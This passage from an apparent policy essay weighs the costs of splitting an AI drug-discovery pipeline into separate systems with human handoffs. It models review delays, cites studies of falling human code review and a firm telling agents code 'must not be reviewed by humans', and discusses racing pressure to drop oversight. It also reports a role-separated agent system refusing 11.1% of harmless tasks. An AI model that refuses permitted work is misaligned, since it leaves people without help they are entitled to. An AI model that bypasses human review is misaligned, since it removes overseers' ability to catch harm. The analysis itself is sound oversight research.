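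People don't have to examine every cycle, though. If a cycle takes c days without a handoff, and people spend h days on a handoff after every k cycles, the work takes

1 + h / (k × c)

times as long as it would without them. With two-day cycles and a three-day handoff after every tenth cycle, that is 1.15, or 15% longer. A single three-day handoff before six years of clinical trials adds about 0.1%. The delay therefore depends mainly on how often results cross the boundary.

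### Cycle times in automated laboratories

In a traditional laboratory, one cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing samples often takes months, according to *UniLabOS* (2025). Automated laboratories are faster, but how much faster varies widely. In one large project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells, and a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that they cut the cost per gram by 40% relative to the best earlier method. The work took six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, and the 36,000 experiments took six months, according to R&D World. Each round therefore took about a month, or less if the six months include setup.

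Single steps can be much quicker. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide. In the dye experiment, Liu and colleagues' agent submitted a sample about every 39 minutes during its longest stretch without a message from the researcher. The table shows how a three-day handoff would affect each.

| Work between handoffs | Time without a handoff | Time with one, as a multiple |
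|---|---|---|
| Six years of clinical trials | 2,190 days | 1.001 |
| One round of the protein project | about 30 days | 1.1 |
| The example with a slow experiment | 11 days | 1.27 |
| The example with a fast experiment | 2 days | 2.5 |
| Testing one batch of 30 catalysts | 2 hours | 37 |
| One sample in the dye experiment | 39 minutes | about 110 |

A company could accept a three-day review in each round of the protein project, which would have added about 18 days in total, but nobody would put one after every dye sample. The catalyst project took 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for conventional methods. Five three-day handoffs would have extended it to about 7 weeks, preserving nearly all of the time saved.

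People also contributed to that gain. The catalyst team used a machine-learning model that experts could read and edit, and *The convergent laboratory* credits the experts' knowledge as well as automation for the result. But those experts were improving the search, while reviewers at a handoff mostly decide whether to let something through.

Slow handoffs also change which experiments are worth running. Liu and colleagues replayed their dye data to see how soon the agent would find the best of 28 samples if it chose each measurement based on the earlier results. It found the best sample at about the seventh measurement, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. If every choice had to wait for a three-day handoff, seven choices would take three weeks. Measuring all 28 samples after a single handoff would take three days and about 18 hours. A company with slow handoffs should therefore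 order bigger batches and accept some waste, at least for quick measurements, though it couldn't do the same with two-year animal studies.

The antibiotic pipeline can avoid most crossings during the design stage. Measurements of whether bacteria die in a dish contain almost no information about people, so an automated laboratory could send them straight back to the scientific system in a fixed format. People would then examine only the final candidates. Liu's researcher did something similar by approving limits once per campaign, although the step from analysis to the next design normally needs a person in every cycle. A different laboratory would have to test the final candidates, because a system that receives thousands of results from one laboratory may learn to produce molecules with flaws that that laboratory's tests miss.

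Crossings between the two systems are harder to avoid once patients are involved. Trial doctors' questions arrive one at a time, and a patient whose creatinine is rising can't wait three days for a team to restate the problem in chemical terms. The doctors need the authority to stop treatment immediately, whatever happens at the handoff.

### When reviewers can't keep up

A three-day handoff takes three days only while the reviewers have time to spare. In a standard queueing model, λ packages arrive each week at random, and a team can review an average of μ packages a week, with some taking much longer than others. The average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is

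1 / (μ − λ)

A team that can review ten packages a week and receives 4.5 will take an average of about 1.3 days to decide on each one. If faster AI doubles arrivals to nine a week, the average rises to seven days, even though the team still has some spare capacity.

Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that somebody else normally reviews before the company adopts them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

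By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The average review took only about 12% longer after a developer adopted AI, a much smaller delay than the queueing model would predict, because people reviewed less. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

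This doesn't seem to have hurt the company so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, without random assignment.

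When reviewers became scarce, the company kept its speed and gave up human review, which is the important result for the antibiotic. That may have been a sensible trade for software, since developers can reverse a bad change within days, but nobody can reverse two years of kidney damage. Requiring two people to approve everything that leaves the handoff would stop the company from skipping review openly, but the same pressure could then create a queue or lead people to approve many things without thinking about them.

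Open-source code for AI research shows a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People usually reviewed those written with AI less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds. AI research code is closer to scientific work than business software is. However, the fall in comments could also mean that the code needed fewer.

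### Expert time and AI time

A faster scientific system may not produce proportionally more treatments, even without an added handoff. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive generations of AI coding tools. With all of the tools, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

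Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0 would mean not at all. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

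where A is the amount of AI work and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Raising A to 2.8, the increase in code changes, raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI work would raise it to no more than 1.26.

This model can estimate how much a handoff reduces output. If A is 2.8 and the handoff takes a tenth of the experts' time away from their other work, H falls to 0.9 and output drops from 1.24 to 1.12. If the handoff instead makes the AI wait so long that it does half as much, A falls to 1.4 and output drops to 1.14. Losing a tenth of the experts' time therefore reduces output slightly more than losing half of the AI's. A company should worry less about an idle scientific system than about physicians who spend their days on routine approvals when they could be running trials.

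The same result makes separation less of a competitive handicap. Demirer and colleagues found bottlenecks in ordinary software projects, where nobody had separated anything for safety. A rival with an integrated system would also have to recruit patients and wait for their kidneys to respond. It would gain from skipping the handoff, but much less than the speed of its AI suggests.

Demand can also limit the gains. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used them during their first three months. According to MIT Sloan's summary, downloads and user reviews didn't grow to match. The new apps may have been worse, or people may have been slow to find them, and the data don't show which. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software. Drug development has slower experiments and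 stricter rules, which probably makes human and physical bottlenecks stronger, but nobody has measured the elasticity in that field.

### Crossings inside a single task

Dividing a task among components can require more messages between them than one might expect. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, built an agent that answers questions about investment portfolios and kept its parts strictly separate. For example, one part chooses the next step, while another decides whether to allow it and carries it out. A manager asked how much carbon her four holdings emitted relative to their revenue, and which of them mattered most. Answering her took 27 messages between parts, counting both requests and replies. Across seven questions, the number ranged from 5 to 41.

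All 27 exchanges were software messages, and the agent completed each request in under a minute. If a person had spent ten minutes on each exchange, the answer would have taken four and a half hours. Yu and colleagues didn't build an unseparated version for comparison, so their count doesn't measure what separation added. It does show that a designer who wants many boundaries probably can't also put a person at every one.

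Their solution involved a person only for consequential exceptions. The software cleared a trade that followed the fund's rules. When a trade broke two limits and the manager asked to go ahead anyway, the software held it until someone else approved it. Queries that only read data needed no approval.

Strict controls can also block useful work altogether. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that a system that divided roles among its components refused 11.1% of harmless computer administration tasks. A scientific pipeline with a short list of permitted actions might refuse more or fewer.

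### A second developer

Using separate developers adds costs that cycle times don't measure. The cost of training depends on the kind of scientific system the company wants. A model trained on a chemical library, like the ones behind NG1, is small, and the company can rent an existing assistant from a developer that has spread its costs over many customers, so there is little duplicate training to pay for.

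Separation costs much more if the scientific system has to reason about open questions in biology. Suppose that training a capable base model costs 100 units and adapting it to one job costs 5. A single developer can train one base model and adapt it to both jobs for 110. Two developers who each train their own base model pay 210 in total. Sharing a base model would save them 100, but they would lose much of the independence they were paying for. Training only on science may also produce a weaker system for the same money.

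Contracts make the pipeline slower to change. In a single company, a chemist who realises that the scientific system's record needs a field for late kidney effects can ask a colleague to add it. With two developers, the same change may require them to agree on a new version of the format, a price for the extra work and a date when both will switch. Until the switch, the handoff team lacks the information. The parties could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on a quick procedure that entitles the handoff team to make safety-related changes.

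Separation can both raise and lower the risk of a leak. A new molecule is most valuable before anyone files a patent on it, and every additional organisation that sees the structure could leak it. But separation limits how much each organisation sees. The scientific system's developer doesn't need the patients' records, and the assistant's developer doesn't need the unsuccessful molecules, from which a competitor might learn what to avoid. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the independent comparison of training data, because both developers will probably regard their sources as trade secrets. They could let an outside auditor make the comparison and report only the overlap.

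Liability is likely to cause the worst arguments. If the drug damages kidneys after two years, the scientific system's developer can point out that the specification covered only one year, the assistant's developer can say the approved summary didn't mention the risk, and the handoff team can say no test had revealed it. Patients would normally sue the company that sold the drug, so separation may make little difference to them. But the company would have to work out which suppliers should share the cost, and each supplier may take less care if it expects to blame another.

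A contract could assign responsibility by stage. The scientific system's developer would be responsible for the accuracy of its stated confidence figures, the assistant's developer for any listed risk missing from a filing, and the company for the specification and the release decision. This would give all three a reason to keep good records. The company would remain responsible for risks that nobody recognised, which seems right, since it chose to sell the drug.

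Despite these costs, separation may benefit the public. Drexler notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that dividing complementary capabilities between organisations could make them depend on each other and make their work more transparent across institutions. But he also expects that accelerating progress driven by proprietary tools could concentrate strong capabilities in one leading group. Separate developers would then be hardest to find when dividing capabilities between them mattered most.

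### Racing

A company that accepts all this will compete with others that don't. If its cycles take five days and a rival's take two, it completes 73 cycles in a year while the rival completes 182. If each cycle improves the result by 0.5% and builds on the one before, the company's result improves by 44% over the year and the rival's by 148%. According to the racing argument, developers will anticipate this gap and drop the handoff.

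Some software developers have already dropped human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains and people who think humans must remain accountable at every step.

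Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside the research loop while it runs at full speed. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching what happens and intervening if necessary. He distinguishes both from participation, which means acting inside the loop and can slow it down. He concludes that developers could automate basic AI research completely and still keep the human roles that matter for safety.

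Drexler's argument fits the scientific system's own loop quite well, as the dye experiment illustrates, but it doesn't fit the handoff, where by design nothing reaches the assistant until people release it. His argument is also about basic AI research, which produces algorithms and tools that need not affect the world directly. He says that developing applications raises different concerns, and he leaves those out. A drug is an application, so we can't use his section on fast research to judge whether the handoff would slow the antibiotic pipeline too much.

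In a later section on how competition affects decisions, Drexler argues that competitors will hand control to AI where a slow human decision can lose the contest, as in missile guidance or financial trading. Strategic decisions usually leave more time, and their quality matters more than their speed. A slow decision can also provide for fast action later. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for an immediate response. In the antibiotic trial, people could decide in advance that doctors will stop treatment if creatinine passes a certain level. Doctors could then act without a handoff.

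Critics of divided systems argue that some conflicts leave no time for people to work between a system's components. An integrated AI with access to all the information could decide and react faster, and they say somebody will build one because others might. This worry seems reasonable for cyberwarfare. It is weaker in medicine, where a company can't get ahead of its rivals by giving patients a drug before the trial ends.

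Drug companies may still refuse to pay for separation if most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose six handoffs delay a drug by 18 days, and each day is worth $1 million in profit. Separation then costs the company $18 million. If separation lowers the chance of a disaster that leads to a $1 billion lawsuit by one percentage point, it saves the company only $10 million on average, so the company will decline. But suppose the disaster would also cause patients another $1 billion of harm for which no court would compensate them. Separation then saves a total of $20 million on average, which is more than it costs.

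### A legal requirement

A law could close that gap by placing the same burden on every competitor. Financial auditing provides a precedent. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after years of misleading accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Critics argued that an auditor with so much consulting income to lose would hesitate to challenge its client.

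Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a public company from keeping that company's books, designing its financial information systems, running its internal audit or providing several other services. The auditor can still do tax work if the client's audit committee approves it first. A similar rule for AI could bar one developer from supplying both the scientific system and the assistant for the same drug.

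The law changed what auditors sell. Non-audit services became a much smaller share of what companies paid their auditors, partly because companies began to pay more for audits. It is less clear whether the banned services had been doing harm. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had corrected their published accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that hadn't. They found no significant link between corrections and the fees paid to the auditor for financial systems or internal audit work, both of which the law later banned. They found some link between corrections and fees for a miscellaneous group of other services. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax work made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from that work.

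This evidence is limited because companies choose which services to buy from their auditors, and many bad accounts are never corrected. It still suggests that lawmakers will find it easier to force a separation than to know which separation helps. The tax result also resembles the argument for integrated AI, that knowledge from one job improves the other.

The auditing precedent supports an independent laboratory and handoff team better than it supports other parts of the two-system design, because they, not the assistant, are the auditor's counterparts. The closest equivalent of Section 201 would therefore prevent either developer from owning the laboratory or paying the reviewers. That would cost much less than training a second base model, and a legislator could adopt it as a first step.

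Existing AI rules require little separation of this kind. The rules Jing lists are mostly about keeping records. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. NIST's control AC-5 calls for separation of duties, but an organisation can satisfy it by dividing work among its own staff and systems. A rule requiring different companies to build the scientific system and the assistant would go well beyond both.

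Governments might not need a new AI law for medicines. If its legal powers allow, a regulator such as the FDA could require every application that relies on AI to include independent tests and a record of the handoff. The requirement would apply wherever a drug's developers were based, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving abroad if it still wanted to sell to American hospitals. New chip materials and software need no comparable approval before sale, so a national rule for them would leave foreign rivals free to skip the handoff, and the racing argument would still mostly apply.
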